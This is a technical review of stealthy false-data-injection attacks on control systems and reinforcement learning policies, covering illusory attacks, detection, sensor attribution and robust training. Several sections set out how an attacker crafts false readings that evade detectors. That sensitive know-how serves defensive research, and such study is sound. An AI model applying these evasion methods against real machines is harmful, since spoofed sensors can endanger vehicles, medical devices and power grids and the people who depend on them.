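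Instability lets the error grow without limit. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, cite earlier results showing that, for linear systems with bounded noise and an attacker who controls every sensor, attacks that are both stealthy and highly damaging exist if and only if the system is unstable without control. Earlier attack methods also required the attacker to know the settings of the controller and the Kalman filter. They show that for a linear system the attacker needs to know only two matrices, one for how the state changes from step to step and one for how the state appears in the readings.

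### Cameras and trained policies

No simple equation relates a camera image to a machine's state, so an attacker can't just subtract s from the image. Khazraei and colleagues extended the construction to camera images. In their model, a camera produces the image G(x) when the machine is in state x, and a trained policy turns images and other readings into actions. The attacker replaces the real image with G(x − s), the view from the false state, and shifts the other readings to match. For a car that steers by lane markings, the attacker moves the road sideways in the image and changes the heading reading by an amount consistent with the false state.

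When the machine's motion follows a nonlinear function f, the attacker can update the hidden error s in two ways. One uses a running estimate x̂ of the true state and sets the next error to s′ = f(x̂) − f(x̂ − s). The other sets s′ = f(s), which needs no estimate, so the attacker can calculate the whole sequence in advance. For a linear machine, both rules reduce to the same multiplication as before.

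The attacker has to know the equations of motion and has to control the camera and every other sensor that the policy or the detector uses. They do not need to know the noise statistics, the internals of the perception network or the type of detector.

The main theorem has four conditions:

- With honest readings, the controller brings the machine back to its operating point quickly after a disturbance.
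- Without control, small deviations grow without limit.
- The machine's motion and the policy's actions change smoothly with the state.
- The attacker's estimate of the true state is accurate enough.

Under these conditions, an attack can drive the machine beyond any chosen distance while no detector beats guessing by more than some ε. If the attacker's estimate is exact, a small enough initial error makes ε as small as the attacker wants. If the attacker calculates the sequence in advance and the machine is nonlinear, pushing the machine further weakens the guarantee of stealth. The guarantees hold only with the probability that an unattacked machine would have stayed near its operating point for the same length of time.

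A controller that settles faster can therefore make stealth easier, although engineers normally want fast settling. On a nonlinear machine, the false readings usually don't fit the equation that genuine readings follow perfectly. A good controller damps the effect of this mismatch as it would a gust of wind, so less evidence of the attack builds up. With a linear machine and a linear controller, the attack's design does not depend on the controller. A sluggish controller would be a poor defence, since it would also handle real gusts badly. Khazraei and colleagues similarly note that a perception network with large errors may leave the attacker without any guarantee of stealth, but also makes the machine perform worse when there is no attack.

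Two simulations tested the theory. The first was an upside-down pendulum, with a network that estimated its angle from images and a policy that worked directly from pixels and a speed sensor. The hidden error started at 0.001 radians. For this pendulum, an uncorrected lean grows about 36-fold per second near the upright position, so a lean of that size passes 1 radian in roughly two seconds. The attack drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. When the attacker calculated the attack sequence in advance, the residuals stayed at the level of an unattacked system.

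In the second simulation, a trained policy kept a car in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attack began with a heading error of 0.001 radians and a position error of one millimetre. At that speed, a heading error of this size moves the car sideways 2.5 centimetres per second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute. Khazraei and colleagues set a chi-square and a CUSUM detector to a 5% false alarm rate and ran the attack 1,000 times. Neither detector raised alarms more often during the attack than before it.

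Neither simulation is a clean test of the theorem, which limits how nonlinear the machine and the policy may be. The researchers state that both simulations are within the limit, but by their rounded published values, the pendulum exceeds it and the car is almost exactly at it. The attacks still worked, which is consistent with the theorem because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

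### Illusory attacks

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise its reward, a score for good behaviour. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar definition of stealth to such policies. An ε-illusory attack reduces the policy's reward as much as possible while keeping KL at or below ε, and a perfect illusory attack keeps KL at zero. The paper measures KL from P to Q instead of from Q to P, but Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions.

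A one-move game shows how false readings can be harmful but detectable. The game starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the policy has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the average reward from 1 to 0. But the policy then sees state 1 in two thirds of the games instead of one third, which reveals the attack.

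A perfect illusory attacker always lies when the game starts in state 1, and lies half the time when it starts in state 2. The policy then sees state 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, the same as without an attack, and its average reward is 1/6. This attack exploits the randomness of the starting state, so it does not need an unstable machine. It works only if the policy never receives its true reward during operation, because the low rewards would reveal the attack.

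Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked policies for four simulated machines. For the perfect attack, they first showed the policy a mirror image of the true starting state, which is just as likely as the original. After that, they fed it observations from a separate simulation that responded to its actions. The policy was in effect controlling that simulation, while the machine under attack received actions chosen for a different state.

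The experiments compared ε-illusory attacks, trained by reinforcement learning, with a standard attack that ignores detectability. Both could change observations only by a limited amount. The detector was one of the best available at the time, combined with a CUSUM rule and set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

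| Task | No attack | Standard attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole, a pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

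The detector flagged the perfectly stealthy attacks about as often as it flagged episodes without an attack, as the theory predicts. However, perfect stealth can limit the damage an attacker does, and these attacks reduced the Hopper's reward by only 29%.

The evidence for the ε-illusory attacks is more limited. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the sensitivity of this detector. In training, they also replaced KL with a simpler quantity, the average squared difference between each false observation and the one that the physics predicts. The attacks evaded one good detector, but a different detector might still catch them.

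The researchers also showed ten graduate students short videos of the pendulum and the cart, and asked them to mark any that seemed to behave differently from an introductory video. The students marked 32.4% of the ε-illusory videos, 34.2% of the honest ones, and more than 80% of those showing standard attacks. This is weak evidence that people can't see ε-illusory attacks. The students judged only about 120 illusory videos and 120 honest ones, so even if all the judgements were independent, people might really mark illusory videos about 10 points more often than honest ones. The cart videos were also only ten frames long.

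#### What later work found

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to camera images. They instead used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce false images that fit what the policy had already seen. One version removes a pedestrian from the view of a car approaching a crossing, and another shows the car as having already crossed. The attacks cut rewards by more than half in various simulated environments and got past every defence the researchers tried. The attacker could see the true state, the policy and every defence. The researchers note that false images that fit the history perfectly are hard to detect without access to the true state.

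Policies with a memory may be harder to mislead. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked policies that combine each new image with an internal summary of earlier ones, which weakens the effect of a single false frame. The attack did more damage than five earlier methods, including one designed to limit detectability, but it reduced a simulated walker's reward by at most 26%.

Other studies suggest that current detectors are easy to evade. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors failed on disturbances correlated over time, and proposed a new detector with a CUSUM version. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of eight detectors, found that ordinary corruption of observations was easy to detect, but that delays and changes in a machine's dynamics needed more care.

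Published scores can also overstate how well a detector works. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing, when the evaluation compared abnormal readings with normal ones from the same point in an episode. Most of the detector's apparent success had come from its score drifting over the course of each episode.

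A detector that checks how readings change can do better than one that checks only their values. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), tightly limited false observations passed a statistical test in a simulated power system, but the differences between successive observations might still have revealed them. The tight limits also reduced the harm. This fits the definition of stealth, which covers the whole record, not only individual readings.

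### Imitating an ordinary disturbance

A stable machine isn't necessarily safe from stealthy attacks. Suppose the attacker adds a constant g to the hidden error at each step:

s′ = as + g

e′ = ae + u + w − g

With a = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the hidden error approaches 1 and stays there. The readings look as if a steady disturbance of −0.1 were acting on the machine. A detector designed for only random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 will soon flag this. But if disturbances of that size are normal, the detector has to allow them, and the attack goes undetected.

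*Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* describes such an attack on a microgrid, a small power network with its own sources, such as solar panels and batteries. Each source measures its own voltage and current. It can't know in advance how much current the local loads and neighbouring sources will draw, so its detector uses an unknown-input observer, a predictor whose residuals do not depend on that current. The attacker exploits this by making the sensor biases φ follow the circuit's own equation:

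φ′ = Aφ + Eg

Here A describes the circuit, E describes how an outside current affects it, and g is a fictitious change in that current. The bias starts at zero, so there is no initial jump. The observer treats the result as an ordinary change in load, and its residual stays within normal limits.

In the proposed defence, engineers shield and filter a few sensors at the point where the sources connect so that the attacker can't reach them. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current leaving that point to equal the total current arriving. A controller calculates the arriving currents from the sources' reported voltages and raises an alarm if their total differs from the current leaving.

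The alarm shows that something is wrong but not which source is affected, so the controller switches extra resistance into the circuits, which changes A. If the attacker keeps using the old A, the biases no longer fit the circuit and the residual rises at the affected sources. A Kalman filter can then estimate each bias, and the controller subtracts it from the reading.

In the tests, the comparison of currents raised an alarm as soon as the attack began. The observers at the two affected sources detected nothing until two seconds later, when the resistance increased to 10 or 20 times its normal value. They then quickly raised alarms. A rival method, which adds a hidden mark to readings before sending them, did not detect the attack because the readings were already false when it added the mark.

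The comparison of currents depends on the accuracy of the controller's value for the resistance of the power lines. With the strictest threshold, an attack could disturb the sharing of power between sources by at most 2 watts without raising an alarm, but the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 71% as the uncertainty in the resistance rose from 1% to 5%. The loosest threshold gave almost no false alarms but allowed a disturbance of 9 watts. The chosen threshold lay between these and allowed 3.5 watts. Its false alarm rate was close to zero at 1% uncertainty but 22.6% at 5%, the level used to represent ordinary temperature changes and ageing.

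An attacker who knows the line resistances can also choose biases at several sources that cancel out in the comparison. Other signs, such as large errors in power sharing, then have to trigger the switch in resistance. The extra resistance wastes some power, although the parts for one converter cost only about $25. The researchers created the biases by changing data on a test network with simulated circuits, so the experiment does not show that radio interference can produce biases that satisfy the circuit's equation.

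### Can real interference meet the conditions?

Most of this work assumes that an attacker can write any value into any relevant sensor. Access to a machine's software or data links could give an attacker roughly that power. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that their image attack may not be feasible by physical means, and suggest altering the camera software or intercepting a connection instead. Interference from outside must meet three conditions that are much harder to satisfy together.

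The attacker must know the machine's dynamics, which is often realistic because the equations for common machines are in textbooks and an attacker can buy the same model and measure its constants. But small errors in the attacker's model make the attack easier to detect. Suppose the balancing robot has a = 1.1 and the attacker believes a = 1.08. The false readings then contain an extra term of 0.02s at each step, which grows with the hidden error. By the time that error passes 1, the best possible detector is about 39 points better than guessing, up from 8. A real detector would do worse because it would not know the attack in advance. An unknown load or a worn motor makes both the attacker's and the defender's models less accurate.

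The attacker must also control every sensor that would reveal the hidden error. For a car drifting sideways, these could include a second camera or an accurate position sensor, but not the fuel gauge. Covered pixels and other reference channels also count as sensors here, because a detector can examine them. If interference disturbs them, a detector could notice even when the main reading is plausible. None of the physical attacks described so far gave several kinds of sensor on a moving machine false values that agreed with one another. Present injection attacks are further from meeting this condition than any other, and the need to meet it is why redundancy helps.

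The condition is much easier to meet when a control loop depends on a single sensor. In the incubator that Tu and colleagues overheated, for example, the heater and the alarm both relied on one skin-temperature reading, so the attack needed no detailed model of the incubator. A detector that also compared the heater's power with the cabin temperature would have been harder to evade.

The last condition is precise control over the false values, but the attacker does not always need to know their exact size. In the balancing robot, a signal that is consistently 20% too strong changes s to 1.2s, which still grows by a factor of a at each step and so obeys the honest equation. With several sensors, the error must be in the same proportion on all of them. An irregular error reveals the attack. If the coupling suddenly changes by 10% when s is 1, the reading jumps by 0.1, or two standard deviations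 of the disturbance in the example. Coupling varies with distance and angle, so such changes are a serious problem for an attacker whose target moves.

Laboratory attacks have met this condition for single stationary sensors, usually when the attacker could see the sensor's output. Interference with CMOS cameras has produced stripes and coloured bands, but not a consistent view of the road from a slightly different position. The theorem about learned perception therefore fits an attacker with digital access much better than one who transmits interference from an antenna.

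Satellite spoofing comes closest to meeting all three conditions from a distance. A spoofer can choose the reported position precisely, and changes in a vehicle's position are simple to model. The spoofer does not control the accelerometers and gyroscopes, but these only limit how fast the false position can drift without conflicting with their readings. Position is also borderline between stable and unstable (a = 1), because a displaced vehicle does not return to its intended path by itself. A spoofer can therefore build up a large error slowly if the navigation software treats the drift as wind or ordinary sensor error.

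## Working out which sensor is wrong

Suppose two thermometers in the same room read 20.0 °C and 24.0 °C. At least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third thermometer reads 20.1 °C, the one reading 24.0 °C is probably wrong. Noticing the disagreement is called detection, and working out which reading is false is called attribution. Attribution requires more sensors than detection, as well as an assumption, in this case that two thermometers haven't gone wrong together.

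A machine that detects an error but can't tell which sensor is wrong may have to ignore all of them. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a drone's satellite receiver and accelerometer during take-off that left its other three types of sensor alone. A recovery method that discarded all five types made the drone climb to 18 metres instead of 10.

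### How many sensors it takes

A machine's state is observable if the sensor readings over some period, together with a model of its motion, determine the state completely. For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position and speed. A position sensor alone is enough to determine both, because two successive positions also give the speed. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because its readings give the distance the cart has moved but not where it started.

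Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, and Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, give exact conditions for linear machines without noise. If an attacker can corrupt any q sensors and make them report anything:

- Detecting the attack requires the state to remain observable after removing any q sensors.
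- Correcting for it, which means recovering the true state, requires the state to remain observable after removing any 2q sensors.

The detection condition works because the uncompromised sensors still determine the state, and the state determines what every other sensor should read, so a false reading must conflict with the uncompromised sensors.

Correcting errors in q sensors takes twice the redundancy needed to detect them, because two explanations can fit the same readings. Suppose the readings fit one state if one group of q sensors is wrong, and a second state if another group of q is wrong. The sensors outside both groups are correct under either explanation. If they alone determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they don't, an attacker can produce readings that fit two different states, and no algorithm can tell from those readings which is correct.

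Fawzi and colleagues write the correction condition as

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ supp(CA²z) ∪ …| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible states, A describes how the state changes from step to step, C describes how the state appears in the readings, and "supp" is the set of sensors in which the difference shows up. The condition is that any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point.

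The number of sensors alone doesn't settle the matter, as three versions of the cart show:

| Sensors on the cart | Bad sensors it can always detect | Bad sensors it can always correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Three position | 2 | 1 |
| Two position, one speed | 1 | 0 |
| One position, two speed | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, suppose the position sensors read 5 and 6 metres, and both readings rise at the rate the speed sensor measures. The cart could then be at either position. If the false reading drifted away from the true one instead, its rate of change would not match the speed sensor, and the machine could identify it. The conditions cover the worst case, in which the attacker knows that a constant offset is safer than a drifting one.

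*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, explains why identifying a constant bias can fail, even though the bias adds only one unknown number per sensor. If some part of the state stays constant by itself, as a resting cart's position does, a constant bias can look the same in the sensor's readings. The survey notes that some models of power networks have this property too.

### How far the theory carries

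An attacker who controls half of the sensors can always defeat correction, however good the sensors are. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every linear system can correct as many bad sensors as this limit allows, which is one out of three or four and two out of five or six. But "almost every" refers to systems whose coefficients can take any value, and in real machines some coefficients are exactly zero. A speed sensor's response to position is zero, for example, which is why two of the three carts can't correct as many bad sensors as the limit allows.

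A model fitted to recorded data can hide such a zero. If the fitted model gives the speed sensor a tiny response to position, the condition is formally satisfied, but ordinary noise would mask the response. Al-Eryani found this problem in a model of a mobile phone network (*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, 2026). A model error of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated number of bad channels the system could tolerate by a factor of three. A margin that measures how strongly the state affects the readings changed by only about 1%, so it is the safer figure to report.

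The best method for finding the bad sensors looks for the smallest group whose removal makes the rest consistent, but in general no fast way of doing this is known. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also study a shortcut that minimizes the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of disagreeing sensors. For readings of 20.0, 20.1 and 24.0 °C, the shortcut gives 20.1 °C, while a plain average gives 21.4 °C. The shortcut can fail where the full search succeeds, because one very sensitive sensor can outweigh several others. The full search is manageable on a small machine. With ten sensors of which at most two are bad, the method of Lee and colleagues has to try only 45 combinations.

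Noise makes both conditions less exact, because a small enough false signal looks like noise. Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting error is limited. Suppose three thermometers each have noise of at most 0.1 °C, an attacker controls one, and the machine uses their average. By their formula, if every reading is within 0.17 °C of the average, the average is within 0.27 °C of the truth. The hidden error in the balancing robot could grow without limit because the attacker controlled every signal the detector received, which can't happen when the uncompromised sensors are enough to determine the state by themselves.

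*Complexity reduction for resilient state estimation of uniformly observable nonlinear systems* (2023) extends the 2q condition from linear machines to one class of nonlinear ones. *Sparsity in control problems* lists noise, nonlinear machines and attacks that change over time among the open problems for methods that update their estimate with each new reading.

### Does the attacker control only a few sensors?

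This argument takes q as given, and that assumption is its weakest part. If two of the three thermometers read 24 °C because the same transmitter is disturbing both, a majority vote will reject the correct one.

Identical sensors are especially likely to fail in the same way. Several drones in the study by Dash and colleagues carry three gyroscopes, which is good protection against one of them wearing out. But if all three are the same model, they have nearly the same natural frequency, so one loudspeaker could disturb them all.

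An accident in France shows the same weakness without an attacker. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 was flying system checks near Perpignan. According to the BEA, the French accident investigator, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet. Workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water got into at least two of the three and later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The blocked sensors disabled the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, and the crew lost control during a low-speed test.

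Sensors of different types can fail together. Dash and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which sound and magnetic signals disturbed a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer at once. The false data affected the state estimate even though a Kalman filter combined the sensors' readings.

Because one interfering signal can affect several sensors, one option is to count groups of sensors instead of single sensors, with each group containing every sensor that the same signal could affect. A drone with three identical gyroscopes, a compass and a satellite receiver then has three groups rather than five independent sensors. The conditions still apply, but the state has to remain observable after removing whole groups. Grouping sensors correctly is difficult because shared cables and power supplies can link sensors that look unrelated.

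Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the set of attacked sensors stays the same while the machine gathers its readings, because they argue that an attacker needs a long time to take over a sensor. That is reasonable when the attacker is breaking into a network, but a person with a transmitter can switch it off or point it elsewhere in moments. Every sensor disturbed at any time during the recording counts towards q. A shorter recording reduces q but gives the machine less information about its state.

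#### Sensors the attacker can't reach

Knowing which sensors are out of the attacker's reach can help more than adding sensors. If those sensors determine the state by themselves, the machine can recover it even when every other sensor gives false readings. In Al-Eryani's network model, some measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker could control, while others come from counters inside the base station. With three trusted counters, the system could tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two.

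The improvement comes all at once, when the trusted sensors become sufficient by themselves, and disappears completely if the trust was misplaced. A robot's trusted sensors would have to be shielded against every kind of signal that could affect them, as engineers tried to do for a few sensors in the microgrid defence.

A machine may also need only part of its state. On the cart with two position sensors and one speed sensor, a single bad sensor can make the position ambiguous but not the speed, because the speed can be obtained from each of the three sensors and two of them will still agree. Al-Eryani found that the network could tolerate one bad channel if the full state was needed, two if the task was only to detect an outage in a cell, and three if it was only to find the total load.

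### What different sensor types add, and what fusion takes away

Sound can disturb a gyroscope and false signals can corrupt a satellite receiver's readings, but neither attack affects the other sensor. The main advantage of mixing sensor types is that an attacker who wants to corrupt both needs two kinds of equipment and has to make the false readings agree.

Different types of sensor rarely measure the same thing, which makes them harder to compare. Two compasses can be compared directly, but comparing a compass with a gyroscope requires adding up the gyroscope's turn-rate readings over time. The comparison then depends on a model and is subject to that model's prediction errors.

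Sensor fusion, which combines several readings into one estimate, can also hide the source of an error. Suppose an estimator finds a cart's position by averaging the readings from a wheel sensor and a camera with equal weights, and an attacker adds 0.5 metres to the wheel sensor's reading. The estimate moves by 0.25 metres. The wheel sensor's reading is then 0.25 metres above the estimate and the camera's is 0.25 metres below it, so comparing each reading with the estimate doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

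Unequal weights can make the correct sensor look worse. If the wheel sensor is more precise and has a weight of 0.9, its false reading moves the estimate by 0.45 metres. The false reading is then only 0.05 metres from the estimate, while the camera's correct reading is 0.45 metres away. Dividing each difference by its normal size makes the two sensors equally suspect again, but two sensors alone can't show which one is wrong.

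An error can also spread through the machine's movements and equipment. In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, Xu, Han and colleagues describe an attack in which false motion readings trigger a camera's image stabilisation when there is no motion to correct. The picture blurs and the perception model misidentifies objects. An engineer looking at the output would suspect the camera, which is working normally. In another attack they describe, a false position makes a car look for its traffic light in the wrong part of the image.

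### Tracing an alarm back to a sensor

DeLorean, a system by Dash and colleagues, starts from a table of which sensors affect which estimates. A false gyroscope reading, for example, distorts the drone's estimated angles and turning rates. When a detector raises an alarm, DeLorean checks how much each estimate has just changed. If two recent changes in the same estimate both exceed a threshold set from normal flights, it identifies the corresponding sensor as faulty. The system uses a factor graph, a diagram that splits a large probability calculation into small ones, but with these definitions the calculation amounts to little more than that threshold rule.

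When several sensors were under attack, DeLorean correctly identified 96% of the attacked sensors and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The tests covered four real vehicles and two simulated ones, but the biases added to the readings were mostly large, such as at least 5 metres for satellite position. A rule that looks for sudden changes is likely to do worse when the false reading drifts slowly, and running it only after an alarm doesn't help if the drift has become steady by then.

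*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack. It uses a graph that links each sensor to the estimates it contributes to. A detector checks each estimate separately, and the system traces alerts back through the graph to the sensors that may have caused them.

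Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sensor is under attack after a check raises an alert. Suppose the probability is 1% before the check, and the check raises an alert 70% of the time during an attack and 5% of the time otherwise. An alert is then 14 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, so one alert raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 14:99, a probability of about 12%. A second alert multiplies the odds by 14 again, to 196:99, or about 66%.

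This treats the alerts as independent, but false alerts tend to come in runs. Suppose that after one alert, the chance of another is 90% during an attack and 60% without one. The second alert multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5, raising the probability from 12% to 17.5%. Andersson and Dán account for this dependence by making the chance of each alert depend on whether the previous check raised one.

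The graph helps when an estimate has more than one source. In the test machine, the position estimate comes from a wheel sensor and a camera, and the speed estimate comes from the wheel sensor and a motion sensor. Alerts on both estimates could mean that the wheel sensor is giving false readings, or that the camera and motion sensor both are. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of attack, an attack on the wheel sensor alone is initially about a hundred times as likely as an attack on both the camera and the motion sensor.

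That ratio depends heavily on the assumption that attacks on different sensors are independent. If there is a 0.5% chance that one transmitter disturbs the camera and the motion sensor together, the ratio falls to about two to one. Andersson and Dán defend the assumption by saying that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. This supports giving every sensor some chance of attack, but it doesn't show that the attacks are unrelated. Their method sets no fixed limit on the number of bad sensors, but its probabilities still assume that several are unlikely to be bad at once.

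### Moving to find out

When the alerts fit two explanations, the machine can sometimes choose a movement that helps tell them apart. Andersson and Dán calculate one state estimate from all the sensors, then rerun the Kalman filter on stored readings without the suspect sensor to get a second. They then choose the action whose predicted results differ most between the two estimates, provided the machine is predicted to remain safe under both.

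In simplified form, the difference between the two predictions is

F + (g(x̂₀) − g(x̂₁))u

where x̂₀ and x̂₁ are the two estimates, u is the action, g(x)u is its effect in state x, and F is the difference that would exist without any action. If an action has the same effect in every state, the bracket is zero and the test movement gains nothing. A push changes a free cart's speed by the same amount wherever the cart is, so pushing it cannot show which position sensor is right.

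A burst of thrust could help a drone check its tilt reading, because extra thrust gives a tilted drone less lift than a level one. This kind of test is of little use against a false satellite position, because thrust has practically the same effect 50 metres further east.

Test movements also disturb the machine's work, so Andersson and Dán use them only when the probability of an attack on a sensor is in a middle range, where more evidence is most likely to change the decision. A simplified model supports this rule. It treats a test as a more accurate sensor with a higher penalty for use, and leaves out the machine's motion. In this model, a test that is worth its penalty for the next decision alone is also worthwhile in the long run, because better information stays useful for later decisions.

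### The cart-pole experiment

Andersson and Dán tried the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, using the wheel sensor, the camera and the motion sensor. Each run lasted 10 seconds and failed if the pole fell past horizontal. They ran each scenario 50 times:

- False wheel readings, for half a second or longer.
- False wheel readings for three seconds, overlapping for two seconds with false motion readings.
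- False readings from all three sensors, one after another.

They compared two versions of their method with five alternatives. One had no defence, and three gave less weight to suspicious readings. The fifth ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions, but it had the advantage of being told when the attack ended.

Some of the alternatives survived the half-second attack. In the longer attacks, every alternative failed in all 50 runs, so the true failure rate of each is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. Both versions of the new method failed much less often. The alternatives had to rely on predictions, which became less accurate as the attack continued, whereas the new method removed the suspect sensor and kept using the others. Without an attack, no method dropped the pole, and the new method's control was no worse than the others'.

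Andersson and Dán tuned one of the two versions on simulated attacks, and it used test movements to check a sensor when that sensor's probability of attack was between 50% and 59%. They tuned the other on runs without attacks, which made this range so narrow that it never used them. The version with test movements did better, especially when more than one sensor was attacked. In the overlapping attack, the version without them kept treating the wheel sensor as suspect after its readings had recovered, because the motion sensor was still causing alerts on the shared speed estimate. The version with test movements cleared the wheel sensor sooner.

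The attack affected all three sensors, but only one gave false readings at any moment. Under the theory, all three would count as corrupted if the recording covered the whole attack. A method that quickly updates its estimate of which sensor is wrong could still find the two good ones.

These attacks added fixed amounts to the readings and made no attempt to avoid detection. The method starts from the detector's alerts, so it could not respond to an attacker who avoided triggering them. The controller was a linear–quadratic regulator, a classical design that calculates its action from the estimated state, rather than a learned policy. The method mainly chooses which sensors the estimator uses, so it could in principle work with a learned policy that acts on the same estimates, but the experiment didn't test this. A policy that maps camera images directly to actions may have no estimator to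 rerun without the suspect sensor, so the evidence might have to come from the policy's abnormal actions.

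## Training policies to tolerate false readings

The defences described so far act only after an alarm, so they can't help against an attacker who never triggers one. Engineers also try to make the policy itself act acceptably on undetected false readings, by including false or missing readings in its training. If a robot walks well with its gyroscope reading 10° per second too high, the error doesn't have to be detected.

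### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual mathematical framework comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. In that process, the machine observes a state s, and its policy π determines an action a, which earns a reward. The machine then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

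The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, who replaces each observation before it reaches the policy:

ŝ = ν(s), with ŝ in B(s)

a ∼ π(a | ŝ)

s′ ∼ p(s′ | s, a)

The policy acts on the false state ŝ, but the machine moves from the true state s. B(s) is the set of false observations that the adversary may use when the true state is s, such as every state within a certain distance of s.

For a fixed policy, a standard iterative calculation finds the worst adversary. Finding the best policy against the worst adversary is harder. In one small example, an adversary who swaps two states makes the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action every time and earn nothing. A random policy still earns something, because the swap doesn't affect its choices. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, since improving the outcome from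 one state can worsen it from another.

They did find a limit on the damage. If R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, then

loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D

where D is the largest total variation between the policy's choice of actions in a true state and its choice in any false state from B(s). A policy that acts almost the same on the true and false observations therefore can't lose much. In practice the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 it is about 19,800 · R_max · D, while the total reward always lies between −100 and 100 times R_max. The formula therefore gives no information unless D is below about 1%.

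Its main use is to justify a training penalty. For a single action with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty in each state is

max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

Training adds a penalty to the usual objective, based on the most that any allowed false observation could change the policy's action. The researchers estimated this maximum either by searching for the worst observation or by calculating an upper bound on how far the network's output could move.

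On the simulated one-legged Hopper, a standard policy earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. A policy trained with the penalty and the search method earned 3,523 and 1,403. On a simulated humanoid, the penalty raised the reward under attack from 884 to 6,074. Simply attacking the policy during training worked badly. The Hopper's reward without an attack fell to 174 when the researchers attacked half of the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked every step.

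### Why memory helps

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by four of the same researchers, introduced a better way to train against attacks. An attacker facing a fixed policy has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed, so the researchers trained a second network as the attacker. Against a standard policy for the two-legged HalfCheetah, the attacker cut the reward from 7,117 to −660, which means the robot went backwards. The researchers then trained the policy and the attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other.

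A policy facing a fixed attacker has a different problem, because the current observation no longer determines the state. Earlier observations and actions can help. For example, an agent that was in one cell of a grid and moved right is probably in the next cell, even if the latest reading disagrees. The researchers show this with an agent that has to cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The attacker can report any neighbouring cell instead of the true one. A memoryless policy that was perfect without the attack repeatedly walked into a trap. A controller with eight internal memory states reached the target almost as well as it would have without the attack.

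They tested this on four simulated robots, using networks with and without memory. The table shows the reward under the most damaging of hundreds of attackers:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Standard, with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
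| Learned attacker, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Learned attacker, with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory did little by itself, but it improved the results on all four robots when the policy had trained against an attacker. Adding the penalty helped a great deal on the Ant and HalfCheetah. However, the penalty can reduce performance when there is no attack. In that case, the HalfCheetah policy trained with only the penalty scored 3,632, about half the standard policy's 7,117, while the combined method scored 6,157.

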